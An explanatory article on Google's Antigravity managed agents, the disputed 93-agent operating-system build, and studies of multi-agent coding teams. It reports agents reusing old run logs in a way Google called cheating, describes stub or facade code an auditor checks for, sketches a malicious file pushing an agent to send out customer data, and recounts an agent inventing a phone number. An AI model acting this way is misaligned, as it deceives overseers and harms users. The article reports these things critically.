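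Google AI Studio, a website for experimenting with Gemini, lets people try managed agents without writing a program and switch tools such as web search on and off. Developers can also export a whole project from AI Studio to the Antigravity desktop app with one click (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and continue on their own computer.

### The updates of July 2026

Google released the first version of the managed agent on 19 May, and an update on 7 July let it work in the background. A program can now start a task, receive an identifier at once, and check every few seconds whether the agent has finished. This is useful for tasks that take minutes, because a dropped connection no longer interrupts them.

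Background calls also make it practical to run several managed agents at once. Google lists no built-in tool for starting subagents, so the developer's program has to coordinate the agents, as the main agent does in the app. For the web shop, the program could start one call per service, wait for all three and combine the reports. If the agents edit files, each should have its own sandbox so that their edits don't interfere, just as subagents in the app use separate worktrees.

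The same update gave developers two ways to add tools:

- **Custom functions** run in the developer's own program. When the agent needs one, the interaction stops with the status `requires_action`. The program runs the function and sends the result in a new call.
- **Remote tool servers** use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. The agent contacts the server directly, so the developer's program doesn't have to do anything during the task. The developer can restrict the agent to certain tools on the server.

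A custom function suits the shop's order database if the database isn't reachable from the internet. An MCP server is more convenient if several agents or companies need the same tool. PPC Land's *Google lets Gemini agents run background tasks without breaking connections* adds that developers can renew an agent's network credentials during a session without losing its work.

*Gemini API Managed Agents* (Schmid and Cocirio, 2026) announced a second update on 28 July, which added hooks to managed agents, made the agents free up to a quota, and let developers choose the model. The investment bank OffDeal, a customer, uses a hook to check the company logos its agent puts into presentations. The bank's founder said this had been impossible before because the sandbox was remote and the bank's checking code "had nowhere to run". The example comes from Google's own announcement, but the problem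 is real for any company that wants to check an agent's work before the agent finishes.

The update also introduced scheduled runs and token budgets. All runs on a schedule share the same sandbox, so an agent that checks the shop's prices each night can compare them with the file it saved the night before. A budget limits the input, output and thinking tokens that one call can use, not counting cached input. When the agent reaches the limit, it stops. The program can continue the task later with a new budget, so a program that always continues automatically has no real limit. Google estimates that typical tasks cost between $0.25 and $3.25, and that complex ones can reach about $5. It doesn't charge for the sandbox during the preview.

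### The September version

On 17 September Google released a second version of the agent, `antigravity-preview-09-2026`, and announced that the May version would shut down on 5 October. Developers had 18 days to switch, which is short notice for software in daily use, although Google had labelled the agent a preview.

The new version has different tools for working with files. Google's release notes list the changes:

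| Task | May version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file | `write_file` | `write_to_file` |
| Edit a file | `write_file`, which rewrites all of it | `replace_file_content`, which replaces a range of lines |
| Read a file | `read_file` | `view_file` |
| List a folder | `list_files` | `list_dir` |
| Search files and code | Shell commands | `find_by_name` and `grep_search` |

Commands and web search work as before. Google said developers who use its sandbox and read only the agent's final answer had to change only the version name. Those who run the tools on their own machines, or whose programs inspect the agent's individual steps, had to change their code.

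Digital Matters' *Antigravity Agent 09-2026* (2026) warns that old code may fail without an error message. Suppose the shop logs every file the agent writes by looking for calls to `write_file`. The new agent never calls a tool by that name, so the log stays empty while the agent keeps editing files.

Hooks may have the same problem. The example that Schmid and Cocirio published in July runs a security script before every call to `code_execution` or `write_file`. If hooks in the September version match the new tool names, which seems likely, the script would still check commands but would no longer check file edits. Google's advice to change only the version name would then be wrong for a developer who copied that example, even if their program reads only the final answer.

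Google also published documentation on credentials on 17 September. If the password for the shop's stock system is in a file in the sandbox, the agent can read it, and so can any malicious package the agent installs. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, which tracks changes to Google's documentation, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the password to outgoing requests instead. The agent can then use the stock system without having the password.

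The version name has stayed the same since September, but on 12 November Google switched the agent's default model from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

### Why editing a few lines is cheaper

With the May version's `write_file`, the model had to output the whole file to change one line. If the file that calculates the shop's prices had 400 lines of 10 tokens each, correcting the discount would take 4,000 output tokens. With the new tool, the model outputs the old line, the new line and their position in the file. The two lines total 20 tokens.

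Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs $7.50 per million output tokens and $1.50 per million input tokens, so the rewrite would cost 3 cents and the short edit a small fraction of a cent. The harness also resends earlier tool calls with the rest of the conversation, so a long rewrite adds to the cost of every later step. The model would also have to copy 399 lines unchanged, and it could alter any of them by accident.

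The new tool doesn't always use fewer tokens than rewriting the whole file. If the agent changes eight lines of a ten-line file, at ten tokens per line, it has to output eight old lines and eight new ones, or 160 tokens. Rewriting the file would take only 100.

Reports that the new editing tool cuts output tokens on file edits by 40 percent are hard to trace to Google, whose release notes for the September version describe the tool but give no figure. An average of 40 percent over many edits is plausible, but it would depend heavily on file length. The total bill would fall by less than 40 percent, because agents also produce other output and usually read far more text than they write.

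### The Google Cloud version

Google Cloud has offered a separate version, the Managed Agents API on Agent Platform, in preview since 19 May, and it also uses the Antigravity harness. Virtualization Review's *Google IO 26 Fills Out Enterprise Agent Stack with Managed Agents* (2026) places it among several products for companies. Business teams can build agents with little code in Agent Studio, while technical teams can use the API to run agents on Google's servers.

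The main difference for developers is network access. In the Gemini API version, a new sandbox can evidently reach the internet by default. In one of Google's examples, the agent copies a repository from GitHub even though the program sets no network rules. On Google Cloud, the sandbox starts without external network access, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. The developer has to list the domains the agent may contact.

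The closed default is less convenient because an agent can't install a missing Python package until the developer allows the site that supplies it. But if a malicious file causes the agent to try to send the shop's customer list to a stranger's site, the request fails unless the developer has allowed that site. Developers can also set network rules in the Gemini API version, but they have to remember to do it.

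Google Cloud also limits what the agent can reach inside the customer's company. The sandbox has no general credentials for the customer's cloud project. If the developer attaches a storage folder, the agent can access only that folder. Google Cloud still advises customers to try each new tool on sample data before connecting it to real data, and to check generated code before using it.

Google Cloud customers can separately connect Antigravity to a cloud project. This connection is for employees who direct agents in Antigravity, whereas the Managed Agents API is for programs that the customer writes. For example, a company's developers might fix its invoice service in the app and have a managed agent check each night's invoices.

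## Did 93 agents really build an operating system?

The agents probably did build an operating system, if the term includes a small one that runs a few simple programs. At I/O in May 2026, Google presented a system that it said a team of 93 subagents had written in 12 hours for less than $1,000. Google described in some detail how the team worked and what it cost, but didn't publish the code. Outsiders therefore have only Google's statements and a short demonstration on stage as evidence that the agents wrote everything from scratch and without help.

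### What the agents built

An operating system manages a computer's hardware for other programs. Its core, the kernel, decides which program uses the processor next and how much memory each one gets. A file system stores data on disk, and drivers let programs use devices such as the screen and keyboard. When an ordinary program fails, the operating system can often report the fault. Mistakes in a kernel are hard to trace because, as *TinyMonOS* (2026), a paper about a later AI-written system, points out, nothing runs beneath the kernel to report them.

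Google asked its agents to build all of these parts. As a test, the finished system had to run FreeDoom, a free set of levels and graphics for the engine of Doom, a 1993 shooting game. This is a reasonable first test because the game needs a system that can load files, manage memory, redraw the screen many times a second and respond to keys.

Doom doesn't demand much else, however. Google listed several features that the system lacked:

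- It had no floating-point arithmetic, which programs use for numbers with fractions. Doom's engine gets by with whole numbers.
- It had no hardware acceleration, so programs couldn't use a graphics chip to draw faster.
- It had no sandboxing, so it couldn't confine an untrustworthy program to a few files.
- It had no just-in-time compilation, which modern browsers use to run the scripts in web pages quickly.

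Google also wrote that the code was not as good as what experienced developers would write, and that undergraduates commonly build basic operating systems in their courses. The result is therefore closer to a student project than to Linux or Windows.

### The keynote

According to the transcript in FindTube's *Google’s New AI Built an Entire Operating System from Scratch in 12 Hours!*, Google's Varun Mohan said on stage that the agents had turned an empty project into "the core of a functioning operating system". A few sentences later he called it "entirely functional", but the first description fits better.

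Mohan opened a terminal in the new system and ran `sl`, a joke program that sends a steam locomotive across the screen when someone mistypes `ls`, the command for listing files. He then tried to start Doom, but it failed because the system lacked the necessary video and keyboard drivers. He pasted a prepared prompt into Antigravity and showed the audience other features while the agent worked. When he returned, the agent had written over 100 lines of code and rebuilt the system, and Doom ran.

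This is hard to reconcile with Google's written account of the same day, in which the video and keyboard drivers are part of the original task and a single prompt produces a system that can play Doom. Google may have removed the drivers so that an agent could restore them live. Or the 12-hour run may have produced a system without them, in which case Doom took at least two prompts and the published cost may not cover the drivers. A hundred lines is a small addition to an operating system, so the discrepancy casts more doubt on the "single prompt" claim than on the agents' ability to write the rest.

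Google also didn't say whether the system ran on a physical computer or in a virtual machine. A virtual machine imitates a small set of standard devices, which makes drivers much easier to write.

### Seven kinds of agent

Google gave the team seven roles, each with its own goals and constraints.

| Role | Job | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Turns the user's request into a structured task, starts the Orchestrator and supervises the project | Writes no code, analyses no logs and makes no technical decisions |
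| Orchestrator | Divides the task into milestones, starts other agents and combines their reports | Never writes code or runs builds |
| Explorer | Studies the requirements and earlier logs, then writes a strategy | Never writes code |
| Worker | Writes the code, builds it and runs tests | None |
| Reviewer | Checks the Worker's changes for design faults, unusual cases and mismatches between parts | Works independently |
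| Critic | Tries to break the solution with hostile tests | None |
| Auditor | Checks that the solution is genuine | Works independently |

Suppose one milestone is that the system can save a file and read it back. An Explorer writes a strategy, and the Orchestrator gives it to a Worker, which writes and tests the code. A Reviewer checks that the new functions work correctly with the rest of the system. A Critic tries to save a file that is larger than the free space on the disk. The Orchestrator collects their reports and can start another Worker to fix any faults. Once the Orchestrator considers every milestone complete, an Auditor must inspect the project before the Sentinel can tell the user that it is finished.

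Keeping the Orchestrator away from code probably saves room in its context window, which it needs for plans and reports. Google didn't say whether it enforced these limits by withholding tools or only through instructions.

MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) considers the roles the most reusable idea in the demonstration. It argues that 93 copies of a Worker would miss the same faults, whereas a Reviewer, a Critic and an Auditor look for different ones. Different instructions do help, but all the roles ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the model is wrong about how a keyboard signals a key press, the Reviewer may well share the Worker's mistake.

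The team replaced stuck subagents, and an Orchestrator that reached its limit on subagents handed its work to a successor through files. MCP Directory praises this handoff for preserving everything in the files. But the outgoing Orchestrator chooses what to write down, so the files can omit something important, just as a subagent's report can.

### The run that finished too quickly

The first time the agents built the whole system, they finished "suspiciously quickly". Google's engineers found that they had forgotten to clear the conversations from past runs, and that the agents had been consulting those conversations. Google called this cheating, added safeguards and started a new run, which produced the system that Google presented.

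Whether the agents broke a rule depends on their instructions, which Google hasn't published. A customer who just wanted an operating system might be glad that the agents reused earlier work, but the reuse made the run worthless as a demonstration of building one from scratch.

The only safeguard Google went on to describe is the Auditor, which analyses the code for shortcuts. If a test saves the word "hello" and reads it back, a Worker could pass by writing a function that always returns "hello". It could also build a facade, a set of functions that look right from outside but do nothing.

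These checks for fakes are useful, but code that an agent takes from an old conversation may be real and pass all of them. The obvious remedy is to delete the conversations or block access to them, which Google presumably did before the fresh run.

Google noticed the reuse because the run was so fast. If the agents had consulted the old conversations for only one difficult part, such as memory management, the run might not have been fast enough to make anyone suspicious.

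### Twelve hours and $916.92

The successful run took 12 hours. Its 93 subagents made 15,314 calls to the model, or about 165 each. Google counted more than 339 million input tokens, and more than 2.6 billion tokens in total, including cached input, output and thinking. At the prices Google charges outside developers, the run cost $916.92, or about 6 cents per call and 35 cents per million tokens.

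That average is far below the model's ordinary prices. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* gives launch prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens. The run cost so little because most of its tokens were cached input, which is repeated text that Google's servers have already processed and stored. Google charges 15 cents per million cached input tokens, a tenth of the normal input price.

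Google didn't break down the bill, but its totals are enough to estimate the number of output tokens. The 339 million tokens of new input would have cost $509, which leaves $408 for the other 2,261 million tokens. If all of those had been cached input, they would have cost $339. Output must account for the remaining $69, so there were about 8 million output tokens.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Estimated cost |
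|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 339 million | $1.50 | $509 |
| Cached input | About 2,253 million | $0.15 | $338 |
| Output, including thinking | About 8 million | $9.00 | $70 |
| Total | 2,600 million | $0.35 on average | $917 |

The estimate is rough because Google rounded its totals and may charge separately for storing cached text. Without the discount, the same run would have cost nearly $4,000.

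Caching also explains two mistakes in MCP Directory's analysis. MCP Directory divides the new input by the number of calls, gets about 22,000 tokens, and concludes that the agents worked with medium-sized contexts. But cached text also takes up room in the context window. Including cached text, the average call contained about 170,000 tokens, more than many of the agents could have needed for a single file or test.

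The other mistake is a Reddit user's estimate, endorsed by MCP Directory, that the same work would have cost $65,000 on Claude Opus 4.6, a more expensive model from Anthropic. The user multiplied all 2.6 billion tokens by Opus's output price of $25 per million. Applied to Gemini 3.5 Flash, that method would give $23,400, about 25 times the actual bill.

Mohan spoke of 93 subagents "working in parallel", but most of them probably did one job and stopped. If all 93 had worked for the full 12 hours, each would have called the model only once every four and a half minutes. The total may also include successors and replacements.

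MCP Directory goes too far in the other direction by concluding that the agents mostly took turns. It reasons that 15,314 calls at three seconds each would fill about 12 hours. But three seconds is roughly the average interval between the starts of calls, which doesn't show how long each call lasted. If each took 30 seconds, about ten would have been running at any moment.

### The "single prompt"

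A few days after the keynote, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, most of them researchers at Princeton University, argued that Google had left out too much for outsiders to judge its claims. All five critics had recently worked on standards for such experiments. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that experimenters say which ability they are testing, record human interventions, publish logs, monitor the agents during the run, rehearse beforehand and report the cost.

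The critics call the "single prompt" misleading because, they write, Google admitted halfway through its post that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. They seem to have misread the post, where that phrase refers to the orchestration prompts, which are the standing instructions for the Sentinel, the Orchestrator and the other roles. Google separately describes the user's request as "a single high-level prompt". Someone could have typed a short request into a system that already contained thousands of lines of instructions.

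The critics still have good reason to ask whether Google tailored the whole arrangement to operating systems. An instruction to test every change would help with any program, but an instruction to set up memory in a particular order before loading the keyboard driver would solve part of this task for the agents. Google published neither the request nor the instructions, so outsiders can't tell how much specific help they contained.

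Google's account offers some evidence that it hadn't. Agents also built a small version of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. They wrote the training software, trained a model on Google's specialised chips, and made an app for playing against it. Google says they then built a photo editor, a messaging app and a collaboration platform. These tasks have little in common with a kernel. But Google gave no costs for them, and it described the AlphaZero work as having "minimal human input", so people may have given some help.

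Google also released the same orchestration to customers as /teamwork-preview. In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, Desmack describes asking a team of agents to restructure software that runs language models on a mix of processors. The team produced about 50 Markdown files, ran tests excessively and made little progress. Antigravity's ordinary agents finished the job with the same instructions. The overhead of briefings and progress files can therefore outweigh the benefit, though one failure by an early preview doesn't settle whether the design suits other work.

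The critics also wonder whether the result was due to the model or to the effort spent on prompting. Google reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't do the task, which suggests that the model mattered, but it didn't describe those attempts. If the engineers had refined their instructions mainly by watching Gemini 3.5 Flash, the comparison would favour Flash.

### Human help and earlier attempts

Google says the final run had "no additional guidance or corrections from a human". Rabanser and colleagues object that Google never defines this phrase. For example, a person might have approved a command, restarted a crashed program or answered an agent's question without thinking of it as guidance. Google describes software that restarts stuck agents automatically, but doesn't say whether people also had to step in.

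Kapoor and colleagues reported this more fully in their own experiment. They asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with five human interventions, and the researchers explained each one. Apple's rules or technical breakdowns caused four, and the agent caused the other by losing track of its login details. Google could have published a similar list without revealing its code.

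The cheating episode shows that Google ran the task more than once, but not how many times. The critics ask how many retries the team needed but don't discuss what those retries cost. That cost matters to a buyer because the $916.92 covers only one successful run. If only one run in four succeeded, and failures cost as much as successes, each operating system would cost about $3,700 on average.

The bill also leaves out the time engineers spent writing thousands of lines of instructions. This matters less to customers, who can reuse the finished instructions. The critics credit Google for publishing an exact cost and token count, which many similar reports don't do.

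### Original code or copied code?

Google itself asked whether this was "real intelligence or just regurgitation." Simple operating systems are easy to find on the internet, so the agents might have downloaded parts of one during the run, or the model might have memorised them in training. Rabanser and colleagues point out that Google reported no comparison with existing code and no search of the logs for copying.

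Google offered AlphaZero as its answer because reproducing a research paper seemed less like a routine exercise. But the AlphaZero paper is one of the best known in AI, and programmers have published many implementations of it. The project shows that agents can handle a different kind of work, but not that they can write software without an existing example to follow.

For many customers this hardly matters, because most web shops and messaging apps resemble earlier ones. Copying whole passages would matter more, since some licences require anyone who distributes copied code to publish their own code too. The critics note that even if the agents copied nothing, patterns learned in training could have made an operating system relatively easy to build.

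### What outsiders can check

As of December 2026, Google doesn't appear to have answered the critique or released the prompt, the code or the logs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that Google's post is effectively a press release and that scientific rigour is a lot to expect from it. Google isn't alone in this, as Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published experiment of this kind lacked at least one element they considered important, such as public logs or a record of human help.

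In the iPhone experiment, the agent invented a telephone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one. Apple approved the app with the false number and a sound switch that did nothing, and the researchers found the false number only when they read the logs. Like Apple's review, running Doom is a coarse test, because a file system could load the game correctly and still corrupt a document when the disk is full.

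The critics nevertheless conclude that Google's experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for long periods "without getting stuck or confused". A reader commented that the critics had just explained why nobody could know this. The reader is right about individual agents, since Google built a mechanism to replace the ones that got stuck. The conclusion is easier to defend for the team, which by Google's account kept going until the system worked.

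Later projects make the basic achievement more believable. In November, *TinyMonOS* described an AI agent that wrote an operating system along with the assembler, compiler and linker, the tools that turn source code into a runnable program. The agent ran scripted tests 125 times, with 23 failures, most of them while it was replacing the human-written tools with its own. An AI can therefore write a small operating system, but a project from six months later can't show how much help Google's agents had in May.

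## When do many agents do better than one?

Several agents tend to do better than one on large programs that divide into nearly independent parts, and on hard tasks where a single agent would stop too early. On ordinary programming tasks, the gains in 2026 experiments were small or zero, often at several times the cost. Parallel agents also speed up work less than in proportion to their number, and frequently save no time.

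### The limit on speed

Suppose one agent would need ten hours to rebuild the web shop. Two of those hours are for work that has to happen in order, such as planning at the start and testing whole orders at the end. The other eight are for separate jobs. Ten agents could do those jobs in 48 minutes and finish the project in 2 hours and 48 minutes, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. A hundred agents could do the separate jobs in about five minutes, but the two hours of ordered work would remain, so no number of agents could make the project more than five times as fast.

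Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n agents, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

In the example, p is 0.8 and n is 10.

| Share of the work that can run in parallel | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

With ten agents, raising the share of work that can run in parallel from 80 to 95 percent nearly doubles the speed-up. Going from ten agents to a hundred while that share stays at 80 percent increases the speed-up by only a third. A developer therefore usually gains more from dividing the work better than from adding agents.

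### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the extra work that dividing a task creates. The main agent has to write prompts and read reports, several subagents may read the same files, and an agent or a person has to settle merge conflicts, such as the one over the loyalty discount. An error in one subagent's report can also spread to every agent that relies on it.

The need for coordination grows fastest when every agent can message every other agent. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 4,278 for 93. Sending all messages through a main agent avoids most of this growth, but the main agent can become a bottleneck.

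Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient team size by having teams of 1 to 32 agents write eight web applications. The average number of tokens per agent was lowest at about eight agents, while the total kept rising. This is a weak reason to use eight agents, because when some token use is fixed regardless of team size, adding agents lowers the average even if they contribute nothing. The average also doesn't account for program quality or development time.

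The time a developer spends reviewing the work also limits the speedup. If reviewing the rebuilt shop takes three hours, ten agents shorten the whole project from 13 hours to 5.8, which is only 2.2 times as fast.

Subagents may even make the review longer. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex rebuild existing programs in runs lasting many hours. With the newest model they tested, and at equal cost, the median program had 16,130 lines with subagents and 8,341 without. The programs written with subagents passed 94 percent of the tests, and the others passed 92 percent. At a hypothetical 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 32 hours to read the median program written with subagents and 17 hours to read the one written without. The subagents' functions were shorter and simpler, so the real difference in review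 time may be smaller.

In *How Google DeepMind Runs Agents at Scale* (Sawhney and Ballantyne, 2026), two Google engineers say that agents produce more code than reviewers can easily handle, so models comment on code changes before people approve them. They give no measurements. The experiments below count the agents' time but not the reviewer's.

### An early comparison at equal effort

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, is one of the first large controlled comparisons of a single agent with teams, of which it tested four kinds. In the first, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the second, a main agent directed the rest. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined the second and third. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement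 and benchmark, and gave each team roughly the same total number of steps as the single agent.

The results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, a team under a main agent averaged 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, because its members could search different sources at once. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than one agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

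On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, teams of agents did 2 to 15 percent worse than a single agent. This test used only 20 bugs per combination, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Their statistical model explains only 37 percent of the variation in scores, so 45 percent is a rough guide. They also estimated that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents working under a main agent. These amplification figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams' actual error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

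The best models in the experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The researchers published a journal version the next year as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The title suggests that newer, more capable models may benefit less from working together.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a mathematical argument for using one agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a team's members pass on. If the messages are made only from C, then

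I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so a single agent that used its context perfectly would do at least as well as the team. This is the "lossy delegation" complaint from Google's forum in a stricter form.

The proof is sound, but its assumptions rarely hold in programming. Models don't use long contexts perfectly. Subagents also open files and run tests themselves, so their reports can contain information that was never in the main agent's context.

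### Commercial tools with and without subagents

Later studies tested products that people use. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 tasks to Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code, once with subagents enabled and once without. Each tool had the same time limit in both conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the shortest and longest kinds of task.

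| Tasks | Codex, alone → with subagents | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71 → 71 | 83 → 59 | 77 → 59 |
| 28 long series of changes (LoopsBench) | 21 → 25 | 7 → 21 | 25 → 25 |

These results broadly agree with the early study. Subagents hurt results on small bugs, most of which one agent could fix alone, and helped somewhat on long projects. But there were only 28 long projects, so Claude Code's gain amounts to four projects and Codex's to one.

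Runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as single-agent runs, depending on the tool. They were also slower on average in 14 of 15 combinations of tool and benchmark. In the 366 cases where a tool solved a task both with and without subagents, the run with subagents was faster in 102, and at least 20 percent faster in 46.

Lyu and colleagues also compared results at equal cost and found that one agent did as well as several or better. They used 30 programs drawn at random from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent gets a working program and its documentation and has to rebuild the program without its source code. Adding subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed from 76.2 to 77.4 percent, but it also raised the average cost from $5.69 to $18.32. Two runs of the same setup typically differed by about 7 points, so a gain of 1.2 points is hard to distinguish from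 chance. With a newer model the gain was 4.7 points, but a single program accounted for more than half of it.

Subagents did save time on a second benchmark, where agents write Python libraries from a description. The average run fell from 26.6 to 19.3 minutes, a speed-up of 1.4 times. The main agent typically started seven to ten subagents. With that many, the formula gives the same speed-up when only about 30 percent of the work can run in parallel. On ProgramBench, subagents shortened the average run only with the newest of the three models tested, where it fell from 60.8 to 52.4 minutes.

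### Why subagents help when they do

In Lyu and colleagues' study, subagents helped more on hard programs, and much of the benefit came from extra checking. On one database tool, a single agent stopped with a program that passed 47 percent of the hidden tests. With subagents, it reached 77 percent. But when the researchers added a short instruction to try every command of the original program first, the single agent reached 75 percent.

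Across the hard programs, the instruction raised the score by 6.7 points and cost 50 percent more, while subagents raised it by 8.8 points and cost 275 percent more. The instruction only works if the agent has a finished program to compare with. Most projects don't have one, though a developer replacing an old web shop could use the old shop.

The average gain from subagents on hard programs shrank with newer models, from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose single agents worked longer before stopping. This supports the prediction in the early study's later title, at least for this model family.

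Subagents also benefit from starting with an empty context. After 8 to 12 hours, single agents tended to keep making small edits to the same code. When the conversation was cleared and the agent continued from its files, it made faster progress over the next hour in all six comparisons. A developer can clear an agent's conversation this way without using subagents.

Subagents are also useful for exploring. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran teams on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most were slower. In the best arrangement, the main agent wrote and tested the code, and the other agents only investigated the original program. This team scored as well as one that divided all the work among its agents, and it cost half as much.

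The explorers could run on a cheap model. A strong main agent with 16 cheap explorers came within 1.4 points of a team of only strong agents and cost 70 percent less. But when the cheap agents wrote the code, the team did worse than its main agent alone.

Google's Orchestrator option does nearly the reverse, with the stronger Gemini model planning and the cheaper one writing the code. The result may not apply to Orchestrator, because it switches models within a single agent and its two models may be closer in ability. Still, the result is a good reason to test the option before using it for difficult code.

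The two ProgramBench studies differ on where teams help most. Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy programs. Their single agents ran at a medium reasoning setting and made only about 20 tool calls per task, so they may have stopped early even on easy programs.

### How to divide the work

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) shows how much the division of work matters. A single agent needed an average of 800 seconds and $0.25 to write a small project. When each parallel agent got its own file, the work took 806 seconds and cost $0.36, because the agents wrote parts that didn't fit together and had to redo them. When closely connected files went to the same agent, the team took 442 seconds and spent $0.18, and its code passed more tests than the single agent's.

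A good division of work also has to cover the connections between parts. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the Lua programming language and gave each of nine libraries to a subagent. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. This omission caused 69 of the 76 failures that the single agent had avoided.

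Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with subagents and found 804 coordination failures. These were the most common:

- **Conflicting edits** made up 26.5 percent. Agents changed the same or related files at the same time. Separate worktrees would prevent many of these, though the agents would still have to merge their changes.
- **Badly balanced work** made up 20.6 percent. Agents spent so long investigating, for example, that they had no time left to write the program.
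- **Bad timing** made up another 20.6 percent. In one run, Kimi Code started 20 subagents on a 40-minute task and waited for all of them, on the assumption that they had two hours. The unfinished program passed 92 of 440 tests.

More messages between agents don't seem to solve this. When Samway and colleagues let agents message one another, scores stayed the same or fell. Agents that work as equals may do worse still. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that coding agents "lose nearly half their capability" when two of them share work. Both results suggest that Antigravity's /swarm command, whose agents coordinate on a message board, could have similar problems, but neither study tested it.

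### A compiler and a web browser

Two of Google's rivals had published larger builds before Google showed the operating system in May 2026. In February, Anthropic reported that 16 Claude agents had written a C compiler. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code, and Lyu and colleagues note that it could build a working Linux kernel. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who ran the project, said it took about two weeks and $20,000.

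Carlini also listed the compiler's faults. It relied on GCC, an established compiler, for a small part needed to start Linux on PC processors. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations were all turned off, and late in the project new features often broke old ones.

At first, the agents could work on hundreds of separate tests. But building Linux was one large job, so all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so different agents found different bugs. This raised p in the formula.

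In January, Cursor announced that hundreds of agents had spent about a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines, but it didn't publish the cost. In an earlier arrangement, where the agents were equals and locked files while using them, 20 agents got only as much done as two or three. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the plans. Outside developers found that the published browser code didn't compile at first. They also disputed that it was written from scratch, because it used existing libraries for some of a browser's basic work. A repaired version could display web pages, with visible faults.

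Neither company gave a single agent the same budget for comparison. The builds therefore show that large teams of agents can produce large programs, but not that one agent would have done worse.

### Evidence on Antigravity itself

No published experiment appears to have compared one Antigravity agent with several. The closest work is *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)* (Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros, 2026), which describes how one small desktop program that plots temperature and humidity was built. A person manually coordinated the original Antigravity editor, Gemini CLI and a model running locally.

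Antigravity wrote six files from one request, but it put the interface, data loading and charts into a single block of code and ignored the requested date format. One of the researchers rated the program, and they didn't build it again with a single tool for comparison, so the study can't show whether dividing the work helped. The tests of rival products are therefore a better guide for Antigravity users.

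### Tasks that suit parallel agents

Parallel agents help most when parts of a task can proceed at the same time. In *RoboTeam* (2026), agents controlled groups of robot arms. Teams finished the median task 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as one agent, and with the largest groups of arms the median time fell from 22 hours to 5.5 hours. The nearest equivalent in programming is a set of modules that have few connections to each other and their own tests. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, eight subagents handled the packaging and checks for a Python library while the main agent wrote its core, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds.

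Separate attempts at the same problem can also help if the main agent can test them. When Codex had to rebuild a game environment, the main agent and a subagent each wrote a version. The main agent combined the better parts into a program that passed 292 of 391 tests, whereas Codex without subagents produced a program that didn't build.

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that single agents reviewed code about as well as teams of specialists, and sometimes better, even though each agent in a team could search for a different kind of fault.

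Teams do worst on short tasks and on those where each step depends on the last. A conversation with a customer is an extreme case. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested mostly small models on airline, retail and telecom requests, and teams' success rates were on average 30.5 percentage points lower than single agents'. A single agent also suits a single bug in the web shop. If the discount is missing because of one wrong line, the agent that finds the line can fix it faster than it can explain the problem to another agent.

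## What can go wrong when the agents act alone, and what limits them?

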